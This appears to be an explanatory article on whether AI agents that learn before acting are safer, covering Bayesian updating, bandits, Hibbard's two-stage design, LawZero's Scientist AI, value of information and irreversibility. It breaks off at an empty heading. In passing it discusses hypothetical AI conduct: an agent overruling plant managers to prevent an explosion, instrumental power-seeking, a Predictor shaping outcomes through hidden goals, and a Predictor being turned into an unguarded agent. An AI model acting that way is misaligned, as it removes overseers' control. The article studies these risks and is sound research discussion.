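# Whether an AI that learns extensively before acting is safer than one that acts on incomplete information

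## What does it mean for an AI to learn before it acts?

A learn-first agent is an AI system that only gathers information until some condition holds, then starts to change things in the world. The idea is appealing as a safety measure because many accidents come from acting on false or incomplete information. But the problem the system is meant to solve continues while the system studies it, and some facts can be discovered only by trying something. Decision theory, statistics and the study of human problem-solving provide many of the tools for judging whether such an agent is safer than one that acts on incomplete information.

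### Agents, beliefs and stopping rules

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a widely used AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that takes in information through sensors and affects its surroundings through actuators. This includes a robot with cameras and motors, or a program that reads files and sends network packets. An observation is information the agent takes in, such as the contents of a file it has just opened. An intervention is an action meant to change something, such as deleting that file.

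In the textbook's account, gathering information is part of acting rationally. A pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking has seen no truck, but that hardly excuses her, because a rational agent would have looked first. Rationality in this account also does not require omniscience. Someone who sees no traffic, starts across and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner did not act irrationally by crossing.

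To compare actions, an agent needs a utility for each outcome, a number measuring how good that outcome is by the agent's objective. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain fell below one half, leaving it would be better. A forecast is useful to the walker because it might lower the probability enough to change the decision. Decision theorists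 measure this usefulness as the value of information.

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how such probabilities should change. *Bayesian Epistemology*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as setting the probability of every possibility that the new evidence rules out to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Suppose an agent tidying a server assigns a folder a probability of 0.5 of being an old backup, 0.3 of being a live database and 0.2 of being scratch space for a running job. It then sees that a file in the folder changed a minute ago, which rules out the old backup. The probability of a live database rises to 0.6 and that of scratch space to 0.4. These new probabilities are the agent's posterior. Updating this way can't raise the probability of a possibility that the agent left out at the start.

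Regret measures how much reward an agent loses by not knowing the best option from the start. The usual setting is the multi-armed bandit, a model in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) gives the common definition of regret as the expected reward from always choosing the best arm minus the expected reward of the algorithm's policy. If a shop charges 100 customers a price that earns $5 per customer, when the best price would have earned $6, its regret is $100.

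A stopping rule determines when an agent stops gathering information and may intervene. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies one in a version of the classic Pandora's Box puzzle. One of several boxes holds a prize worth 1. Each turn, the agent either checks a box, which multiplies its eventual winnings by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, or commits to a box and ends the game. The best policy is to check the most likely remaining box until the posterior probability that some box holds the prize exceeds γ, then commit to that box.

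Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 0.9, guessing immediately wins 0.6 on average, while checking first wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.864. If γ is 0.5, the agent should guess immediately, even though it has the same information. How much the agent should learn before acting depends on how much it loses by checking and how much it loses by making a mistake. In this game a mistake loses only the prize, so it does less harm than the mistakes that worry safety researchers.

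### Finding out and changing things

The idea of an agent that only gathers information assumes that gathering information can be distinguished from doing things. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) distinguishes the two in people, using recordings of Tetris players. Pragmatic actions bring someone physically closer to a goal. Epistemic actions uncover information that is hidden or hard to work out in the head, as when hikers scout unfamiliar ground before deciding where to camp.

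Some Tetris players slid a falling piece to the wall and back before dropping it, which let them count columns but gained them nothing on the board. They did this in only about 1% of drops, mostly when they were likely to misjudge the column. Intermediate players normally dropped a piece from about 13 squares up, but from about 19 when they had first slid it to the wall.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the distinction to agents built on language models. It uses a Rubik's Cube as an illustration. Turning one face changes the puzzle, while rotating the whole cube only reveals a hidden side. The paper divides epistemic actions into acquiring evidence (searching, asking a question), transforming it (breaking down an overall figure to show a pattern) and probing, which means setting up a situation to observe the response. For example, an agent might probe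 an unknown material by wiring it into a circuit to see whether it conducts. An agent can take only the epistemic actions its tools allow, so one that can only search cannot run an experiment, however much it would learn from one. The paper also notes that observers cannot tell an action's purpose just by seeing the action.

This makes a rule of "find out, but do not intervene" harder to write than it sounds, since both tests and questions can do damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda on AI accidents, describes an office-cleaning robot that experiments with ways of mopping. If it tries a wet mop in an electrical outlet, it will learn something but also cause damage. Similarly, if an assistant writes to a company's staff to ask how they would feel about moving to another city, it tells them that a move is under discussion. Some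 will start looking for other jobs, and the replies will come from people whom the question has alarmed. Liu and colleagues make the general point that probing an agent or a group may alter the behavior the inquiry was meant to reveal.

An action taken to learn something can also change the world, and its safety depends on what it changes. Kirsh and Maglio's epistemic actions, for example, were physical moves in the game. The designer of a learn-first agent has to specify which ways of learning the agent may use, based on what they disturb. Reading an existing record disturbs very little, but experimenting on a live system may disturb a great deal. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between buying a tiger and buying a book about tigers. The book is plainly safer, but some information may not be in any book, perhaps including the location of traps, which are states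 that no agent can leave.

### What there is to learn

Whether an agent knows enough also depends on what it is learning about. It may not know how the world works, what people want, or what it has permission to do, and learning about one of these does not necessarily teach it about the others.

Suppose the cleaning robot finds a phone on the office floor after hours, next to a candy wrapper. It may know exactly what the trash compactor would do to both. It also needs to know that someone will want the phone back but not the wrapper. Even then, it may not know whether it is allowed to unlock a private office to leave the phone on a desk.

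Amodei and colleagues separate the first two kinds of ignorance when they classify accidents. A system with the wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A system with the right objective can still do harm because it has too little data or false beliefs. Studying the world for longer fixes only the second problem, unless the system also treats its objective as something to learn about. Permission differs from both because a person grants it and can take it back. After watching the office for a year, the robot would know who usually opens that door, but not whether it is allowed to open it.

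### Training and deployment

An AI system can learn in training, when its developers adjust its parameters, and in deployment, when it works on somebody's task. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text without taking any actions. In that sense, every deployed language model has learned before acting, from more text than a person could read in a lifetime. It usually lacks the facts of its particular task, such as who owns an account or what a customer agreed to last week.

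Ding and colleagues built a coding task that isolates the gap. The agent must load a data file without knowing its delimiter, its quote character or how many header rows to skip. The filename gives a hint, and a small model trained on such filenames guesses each attribute correctly about 67% of the time. It could hardly do better, because the researchers chose the formats at random and the most likely option came up about that often. If the three attributes vary independently, an agent that relies on its training will get all three right for roughly three files in ten. The agent can determine any one of them for certain by running a quick test on the file.

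In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the term "premature exploitation" for acting on knowledge from training in an unfamiliar setting. They put language-model agents into three simulated environments with no task and up to 100 steps to explore, then measured how much of a prepared checklist of places, objects and other facts each agent discovered. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, covered 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after further training that rewarded only finished tasks. Adding rewards for exploration to the training raised its task success rate from 73.9% to 77.2%, even when it got no separate time to explore. An agent's tendency to explore before acting therefore depends partly on its training, and the ordinary way of training agents to complete tasks can reduce it.

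### Three policies

An agent that does not yet know enough has three broad options. It can learn before acting, act on its best current guess, or learn while acting and ask or hold back when unsure.

The simplest version of learning first is the Explore-first algorithm in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), which tries every option, or "arm", a fixed number of times and then sticks with whichever did best. It performs poorly during the trial phase because it keeps trying arms that have already done badly. Each trial is also a real choice with a real payoff, so Explore-first learns before acting only in a loose sense. A stricter version would only watch and read before acting. The Explore-then-Act procedure of Ye and colleagues is closer to the loose version. Its agent spends a fixed number of steps trying things in the environment without a task, writes a summary, and then receives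 the task with the summary in its prompt. Exploring first does not always help. When the explorer had only ten steps, its notes made the agent that used them do worse.

The bandit literature calls acting on the best current guess the greedy strategy, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that it fails. In a simple example, one treatment works eight times in ten and another five times in ten, and the agent tries each once. With probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the better treatment fails and the worse one works. From then on, the agent's estimated success rate is zero for the better treatment and above zero for the worse one, so it never tries the better treatment again and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake.

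Research on learning while acting has focused on when an agent should ask for help and when it should hold back. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the agent a mentor it can consult. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average regret per step and the frequency of its questions both shrink toward zero, even when some errors are permanent. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose without limit. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty indicates that further optimization is risky.

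These policies overlap. A learn-first agent that sets a low enough bar for when to stop learning is acting on its best guess, and an agent that abstains from everything for its first month is a learn-first agent for that month. The policies differ in how often the agent must decide whether it knows enough to act. A learn-first agent decides this once, for all its later actions, while an agent that learns as it acts must decide it again each time.

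### What "safer" can mean

Whether learning before acting is safer can depend on whether "safer" means less total harm or fewer irreversible harms. Suppose a fault in a chemical plant does one unit of damage a day. A patient agent studies the plant for 100 days and then repairs the fault without error, by which time the fault has done 100 units of damage, all of it reparable. A hasty agent makes the repair on the first day, with a 1% chance of an explosion that does 1,000 units of permanent damage, so the expected damage is 10 units. The hasty agent causes less total harm on average, but only the patient agent avoids any risk of irreversible harm. If the explosion would do 100,000 units of damage, the hasty agent's expected damage rises to 1,000 units, and the patient agent is safer in both senses. Amodei and colleagues describe criteria that don't rely on the average, such as judging a policy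 by its worst case. By that criterion, the patient agent is safer for either size of explosion.

People also call a system safer when it leaves them more control. Amodei and colleagues list human oversight among the ways to make exploration safe, but warn that an agent may take exploratory actions too often or too fast for anyone to check. Control can conflict with both of the other measures. If the plant's managers must approve every step, they stay in charge even when they approve the step that causes the explosion. A very well-informed agent might prevent the explosion by overruling them, but this would leave them with no say over the plant.

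## Why might an AI that learns first be safer?

The case for learning before acting has three premises:

1. Much of the harm that an AI system could do would come from false beliefs about how the world works or about what people value.
2. Learning makes such beliefs rarer.
3. A system that does not act cannot do this harm while it learns.

If they all hold, a system that learns first and intervenes later should do less harm than one that intervenes at once.

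Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives an example of a dangerous false belief about the world. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. Hibbard also describes what can go wrong when an AI does not know what people value. A human manager told to "maximize profits" knows that this does not include theft, but an AI given the same instruction may steal whenever it can avoid the legal penalties. Learning that people object would not stop it if its objective stayed fixed.

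The premises can fail in other ways too. An agent may not learn what is dangerous by watching, and it may conclude too early that it knows enough. A system that does no harm while it learns may let harm from other causes continue. Later sections examine these possibilities and whether an agent that has finished learning would still let people correct it.

### Hibbard's two-stage design

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) presents a design for an agent that takes its objective from what it learns about people. Hibbard started from the problem that an AI that shared human values would have no reason to do things that people hate, but people cannot write their values down accurately. He describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men happily explained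 why they had preferred it.

Hibbard compares giving an AI human values to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than rules written by linguists. He concludes that an AI should learn human values statistically as well. But learning them this way requires a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows human values.

His solution divides the work between two agents. The first-stage agent learns a model of the world and of every person in it, but does not act. The second-stage agent takes over later and acts on the values it finds in the model.

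The first-stage agent works from a history *h*, a record of actions and the observations that followed them. It looks for the program *q* that best explains the record:

λ(*h*) = argmax over *q* of P(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*)

"Argmax" means the *q* that makes the expression after it as large as possible. P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that program *q* would produce the recorded observations, given the recorded actions. ρ(*q*) is the prior, the probability of *q* before any evidence. Hibbard sets it to 4^(−|*q*|), where |*q*| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit divides the prior by four. By Bayes' theorem, the program with the largest product of P(*h* | *q*) and ρ(*q*) is the most probable explanation of the record.

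Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A rival program that lists "1, 0, 1" produces them with certainty, but its score is divided by 4 for each bit it is longer than the first program. If it is one bit longer, it scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, which is higher than 0.128. If it is two bits longer, it scores 1 × 1/16 = 0.0625, which is lower. The list has to grow with the record, so a short program that captures a real pattern will eventually score higher.

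The same kind of list shows that the search is finite. If a program that lists the whole record is *n* bits long, any longer program must score lower, so the agent needs to check only programs of up to *n* bits. Hibbard accepts that there are too many of these to check in practice.

To be accurate, the model has to cover what happens when an AI acts, so the record must contain actions. The first-stage agent isn't allowed to act, so Hibbard has many separate AI systems act in its place. These surrogates have about human ability, and he assumes they are safe. In the 2015 version, each surrogate talks with only one person and never with another surrogate, so none can build a model of society as a whole. Hibbard worries that an AI with such a model could work out how people influence one another and use this to steer politics.

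The first-stage agent watches people, surrogates and physical objects for a period that its designers set, then stops. The designers can get a better model by allowing more time or computing power, but the two-stage design includes no test of whether the model is good enough when the time is up.

The second-stage agent assigns a utility to each possible future by asking the simulated people in the model to rate that future from 0 to 1. It averages their ratings, giving extra weight to improvements for people whose ratings are low. Hibbard saw that if the agent used the ratings people would give once that future had arrived, it could raise them by altering people until anything pleased them. He therefore has it ask a model of each person as they were at the handover, which explores a simulation of the future before rating it. The average includes only people who were alive at the handover,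 because otherwise the agent could raise it by creating new people who are easy to please.

### What the proof shows

Hibbard proves that the first-stage agent will report its model accurately and take no "unintended instrumental actions", which are steps that serve an agent's objective but that its designers never wanted. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only objective is to compute pi destroys humanity to remove a threat and get more computers.

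The proof relies on the order of events. An explanation's score depends only on the record and the program, and the record is complete before the agent starts to compute. The agent can't change the record, so it can raise the score only by finding a better program. The agent also makes no predictions. The record may contain evidence of what people plan to do with the model, but the agent never works out what its report will lead to, so it cannot slant the report toward a result.

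This proof covers an agent that only performs one calculation, and performs it exactly. A real system would have to approximate the calculation, so more computers would help it find a better program. It would not plan to seize them if it made no plans at all, but the proof assumes that the agent makes no plans and does not show that a trained system would make none.

An accurate report can also contain a false model. Suppose the most probable explanation of the record, with a probability of 0.5, implies that people would welcome some change, while another, with a probability of 0.4, implies that they would hate it. The first-stage agent faithfully reports the more probable explanation, and the second-stage agent plans without considering the other.

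Hibbard has no proof that the second-stage agent avoids all unintended behavior. He argues that every sane person would give human extinction almost the lowest possible rating, so the agent would never cause it in order to raise its utility. This argument holds only if the model from the first stage correctly predicts which actions lead to extinction and its simulated people rate futures as the real people would. He admits that the simulated people would be picturing a future rather than living in it, and that human values do not fully meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function.

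### Can an agent's life be divided in two?

The first-stage agent can stay harmless because surrogates act in its place. These surrogates must already be safe, have human-level ability and talk with everyone whose values the model should include. Anyone who could build them would already have solved a large part of the safety problem. Keeping the surrogates apart prevents them from modeling society, but one could still give dangerous advice to the person it talks with. Hibbard's design might help people get from safe human-level AI to safe AI that is more capable, but they would still need another way to build the safe human-level AI.

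Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, object to splitting learning and acting into two stages. They argue that nobody can finish the model of the world before the agent starts to act, if only because new people with unknown values will be born. They also think the agent does not need to learn in complete safety. An "infant" AI cannot form a dangerous plan if its model of the world is too crude to represent one, so its safety only needs to keep up with its capabilities. They propose that the agent improve its model, values and abilities together.

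They tried part of this approach on a simple simulated agent. One state was dangerous, but the agent's ordinary rewards did not reflect the danger. For a time, the agent also received "social" rewards, which represented guidance from others. The researchers then changed the ordinary rewards at random and had the agent use the values it had memorized in place of the social rewards. They concluded that the approach was feasible. However, this agent acted from the beginning and could learn about the dangerous state by entering it, which would not be a workable way to learn about a real trap.

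The argument about infant AIs applies better to deliberate plans than to accidents. An AI may need a detailed model of the world to scheme against its owners, but a cleaning robot can put a wet mop in an electrical outlet because it knows very little. Matching safeguards to capability also requires people to know how capable the agent is. If its abilities grow faster than people realize, the safeguards will be too weak.

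The objection about new people is harder to answer, and Hibbard partly concedes it in his design. In the 2012 paper, he has the second-stage agent learn a new model periodically, perhaps at every time step. He thinks it should also update its utility function, although he sees risks in letting that function change. In 2015 he says that leaving an AI to serve values people have outgrown is the bigger risk, and asks whether anyone would want today's world run on the prejudices of past centuries. He also argues that agents of this type gain from continued observation.

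With this change, only the agent's first round of learning takes place before it acts. Afterwards it learns while acting, from people its decisions have already affected. The proof for the first stage cannot cover this later learning, because the proof depends on a record that the agent had no part in making. Hibbard's rule of using people's present ratings removes one reason for the agent to manipulate them, but the agent's actions can still change their values as a side effect.

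Hibbard later found support for his approach in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) compares his 2012 design with three principles from Russell's book *Human Compatible*: a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behavior. He says his agent maximizes a sum of the utilities of modeled people, knows nothing about their preferences until it has learned a model, and learns that model by interacting with its surroundings, including people.

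The two approaches differ most in how they handle uncertainty. Hibbard's agent waits while it knows nothing about people's preferences, then acts on a single model. That model may assign probabilities to what a person prefers, but the agent no longer considers competing models. In an assistance game, the setting most closely associated with Russell's principles, the machine acts while it is still uncertain and can learn from how people respond.

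### A predictor that never takes over

A newer proposal keeps only the learning stage. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and answers questions with probabilities, but has no goals of its own. They suggest it could help scientists with research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build more capable AI safely. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025.

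The central part is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, to which the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05. LawZero plans to label its training data so that the Predictor can tell facts from claims. If a web page states that the Earth is flat, the data will record that somebody wrote this, and the Predictor will have to infer whether it is true. LawZero hopes the Predictor will then learn to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating it.

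Even an accurate predictor might be dangerous if it could make its predictions come true. LawZero compares this to a player on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. To avoid giving the Predictor an incentive to do this, LawZero wants its training to depend only on fixed data, and never on what happens after someone uses an answer. LawZero calls this "consequence invariance". Hibbard's proof uses a similar idea, since his first-stage agent cannot alter the record it must explain. But that agent makes no predictions, whereas people can ask the Predictor what its own answers would cause.

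A separate program uses such forecasts to decide which answers to release. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% probability. The program then has the Predictor estimate the risk of harm if the user sees this number and if the user sees nothing. In LawZero's example, releasing the number has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the program withholds it.

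A learn-first agent is eventually allowed to intervene, but the Predictor never is, and it does not seek out information either. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that if two theories fit all the past data equally well, the system averages over both and has no drive to run an experiment that would tell them apart. This avoids the risks of experimenting, but the system may stay uncertain about something important unless people collect the missing evidence. Averaging also keeps both theories under consideration, while Hibbard's first-stage agent would report only one.

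The main mathematical argument for the design is about hidden goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider harms that one wrong answer is unlikely to cause. To bring about such a harm, the Predictor would typically have to understate the danger many times in a coordinated way. They prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a Predictor that would do this:

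probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues group the Predictors that could arise from random starting settings by how badly each does on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is a limit on how much training can multiply that share. If, for illustration, *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because few Predictors would by chance make the combination of errors needed to be dangerous, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

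The proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, although learning first should prevent such mistakes. For these, the design relies on safety margins and on withholding answers when uncertainty is large. The proof also does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built on top of the Predictor.

LawZero describes its argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and it has proposed experiments to test them. The system is unfinished, and the paper sets requirements for labeling the training data but does not give a complete method. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products will initially check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining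 the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

### Would anyone use it?

The main practical objection has been that people want agents, and the Scientist AI is not one. Rob Wiblin raised this with Bengio in an interview recorded in April 2026 for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Bengio replied that a system without goals could already make existing agents safer, because blocking a harmful action requires only a prediction that it will do harm. He also said that his team was designing an agent based on the same principles. Such an agent could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates.

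Such an agent would have two stages, like Hibbard's, with one part that learns and another that acts on the results. Bengio expects to prove similar guarantees for it, but the 2026 proof covers only the Predictor. A Predictor without goals can still become part of a system that has them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a malicious user could turn the Scientist AI into an unguarded agent by asking what to do to reach a goal and feeding back the result of each action.

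Critics also worry that the Scientist AI will arrive too late. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that actively seeking information is usually the best way to do science. If so, a system that cannot explore would always lag behind AI from laboratories that allow exploration. Bengio told Wiblin that with so much at stake it would be irrational not to try, even without a guarantee of success.

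That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not answer the criticism that the Scientist AI may know too little. The Predictor can learn from the results of other people's experiments, so it can keep up without running its own. To work as a check on other systems, it must foresee what their actions will cause, though it does not need to be good at acting itself. If a more capable agent tries something that the Predictor's training data did not prepare it for, the Predictor may fail to recognize the danger.

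## When is waiting for more information worth the delay?

Hibbard left the length of his first stage to the designers. Decision theory has a rule for choosing it, which is that an agent should keep learning while the value of information is positive, and then decide. This value is the rise in expected utility from learning something before choosing, minus the utility lost in learning it. An ideal agent that lost nothing by learning would never have a reason to hurry. Learning takes real agents time, if nothing else, and a designer who underestimates the resulting loss will build an agent that waits too long.

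### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian, an agent that updates its probabilities correctly and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells the puzzle. A gambler can calculate a horse's chance of winning from the single fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from everything the gambler knows about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both answers are correct relative to their evidence, so it is unclear why the gambler should prefer to bet using the second. Good's answer was that a gambler who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well, and often better. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson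 had published a closely related argument in 1931.

The proof compares acting now with looking first. An agent that acts now must pick one action and live with it whatever the evidence would have shown. An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result. If P(*e*) is the probability of result *e*, and EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected utility of action *a* after that result, then:

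Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

When information is free, looking first is worth at least as much as acting now, because an agent that looks first can still take the same action whatever it finds. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to taxation. A government that wants the highest total income will do at least as well by choosing the best tax system for each US state as by choosing a single system for the whole country. Looking first and acting now are worth the same when one action is best after every result, so free information has value only if it might change the decision.

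The proof assumes that looking takes no money or time, forfeits no opportunities, and doesn't change how well the available actions turn out. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a philosophy blog post, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader would enjoy the novel more, but a plot summary would reveal the villain and spoil it. Asking other people questions can also change how well actions turn out, as when an assistant alarms a company's staff by asking about a move.

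Free information can also hurt when someone else has already planned around an uninformed choice. In another case from the same post, a psychologist puts $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks a person would pick without evidence. A person who picks that way can expect to get the dollar. But someone who reads a note with a 90% chance of naming the right box will follow it, and can then expect only 90 cents.

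The agent must also update correctly, which can be hard. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that points to one of 60 positions. A glance shows where the hand is, give or take one position. Bets on odd and even positions each cost 60 cents and pay $1 if they win. Someone who hasn't looked should decline both bets. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the viewer bets on even and loses. The viewer loses in the same way wherever the hand points. A viewer who knew that the glance had left exactly those three positions could work out that the hand was in the middle, but Ahmed and Salow argue that people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute this.

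*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem also fails for agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, under the plausible existing rules for how such agents should decide. The standard reply, which the philosopher Gregory Wheeler describes as lore, is that every apparent exception involves a hidden drawback of learning. This fits the crime novel, where the reader loses suspense. It fits the clock less well, since the viewer loses money only by drawing the wrong conclusion from a free glance. An AI that misjudges how much its evidence shows could likewise be worse off for having collected it.

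### A test that takes time

Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's computers is deciding whether to install an update. With probability 0.95 the update is harmless and brings a gain of 10. With probability 0.05 it is harmful and causes a loss of 100. Not installing it is worth 0. Installing the update now has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

The agent can first run a test that is right 90% of the time, whether the update is harmless or harmful. The test returns "safe" with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The probability of harm is then 0.005 / 0.86, or about 0.6%, and the agent should install. The other 14% of the time, the test gives a warning, and the probability of harm rises to about 32%. Installing would then lose about 25 on average, so the agent should abstain. The test therefore raises the agent's expected utility to 0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 100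 = 8.05.

Now suppose each test delays the decision, each delay lowers the value of the outcome by 1, and the tests make their errors independently. Tests that tend to make the same errors would be less useful.

| Policy | Expected utility before delay | Average cost of delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install now | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Test once | 8.05 | 1 | 7.05 |
| Always test twice | 8.455 | 2 | 6.455 |
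| Test again only after a warning | 8.455 | 1.14 | 7.315 |

Testing twice every time is worse than testing once. A second test after a "safe" reading is useless because the agent will install the update whatever the result. Even if the second test gives a warning, the two readings cancel out and the probability of harm returns to 5%, which is low enough to install. After an initial warning, a second test might clear the update, so the best of these four policies is to test once and repeat the test only if the first gives a warning.

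The right amount of testing also depends on how much harm a bad update would do. If a harmful update reduced utility by only 10, the agent should install it even after a warning, so the test would be worth nothing. With the original loss of 100, the first test raises expected utility by 3.55. If the delay reduced expected utility by more than that, the agent should install the update at once and accept a 5% chance of harm.

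In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this calculation to agents built on language models. The model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and proposes some questions. For each question, it simulates the likely answers and estimates how much they would improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user, and otherwise acts. The tasks included guessing an animal, where a right answer was worth 1, and diagnosing a patient, where it was worth 10. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

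Because the method evaluates only one question at a time, the agent can stop too soon. In the update example, the probability of harm after two warnings is 81%. One "safe" reading would lower it only to 32%, and the agent would still abstain, so the next test has no value on its own. Two "safe" readings in a row would change the decision, and continuing to test would be worthwhile if the penalty for each test were 0.1 instead of 1.

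### Two thresholds for stopping

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a general stopping rule for repeated tests during the Second World War. His sequential probability ratio test tracks how many times more likely the readings so far are if the update is harmful than if it is harmless. In the example, each warning multiplies this ratio by 9 and each "safe" reading divides it by 9. The tester sets an upper and a lower threshold and continues while the ratio stays between them, rejecting the update if the ratio reaches the upper threshold and accepting it if the ratio reaches the lower one.

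Wald showed how to choose the thresholds from the error rates the tester will tolerate. If α is the acceptable chance of rejecting a harmless update and β the acceptable chance of accepting a harmful one, the upper threshold is about (1 − β) / α and the lower about β / (1 − α). With both set at 2%, the thresholds are 49 and 1/49. Testing then ends when one kind of reading outnumbers the other by two, which gives a ratio of 81 or 1/81. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates this low needs fewer readings on average.

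An agent can also set its thresholds according to how bad errors and delays would be. In the update example, the best rule is to install as soon as "safe" readings outnumber warnings by one, and to give up when warnings lead by two. After one of each, the agent knows no more than at the start, so it tests again. This rule nets about 7.59, compared with 7.315 when the agent may retest only once.

The agent needs stronger evidence before acting when a mistake would do more harm. If a harmful update would lose 1,000 instead of 100, "safe" readings should outnumber warnings by two before the agent installs it, and the acceptable probability of harm falls from about 1 in 170 to about 1 in 1,500. As the loss from each test grows, the thresholds move closer together, until the agent should decide without testing. No number of "safe" readings brings the probability of harm to zero, so an agent that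 insists on certainty will test forever.

### Choices that nobody can reverse

Waiting is worth more when nobody can undo the action. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974, and Claude Henry showed it independently the same year. Suppose a government is considering a dam with a utility of 10, but there is a 0.4 probability that the valley contains a rare plant worth 20, which the water would destroy. Building now has an expected utility of 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 2. Botanists will find out within a year whether the plant is there, and a year's delay reduces utility by 1. If the government waits and builds only if the plant is absent, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Building now would give up the chance to use the botanists' findings. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open its option value.

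The fact that a decision is irreversible favors waiting only if waiting brings information. If no botanists were coming, the government would know no more in a year than it does today, and waiting would be worth 2 − 1 = 1. The case for waiting is also weaker when the decision can be reversed. If the government could drain the valley for 2 and the plant would grow back, building now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, slightly more than waiting for the report.

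Inaction can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a flood in the coming year will wash away a historic bridge worth 30, and that only building the dam now would save it. The expected loss is 4.5, so waiting is worth 0.5 and building now is the better choice. A learn-first agent's default of doing nothing is safe only if the situation will not get permanently worse while the agent learns.

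### What delay costs

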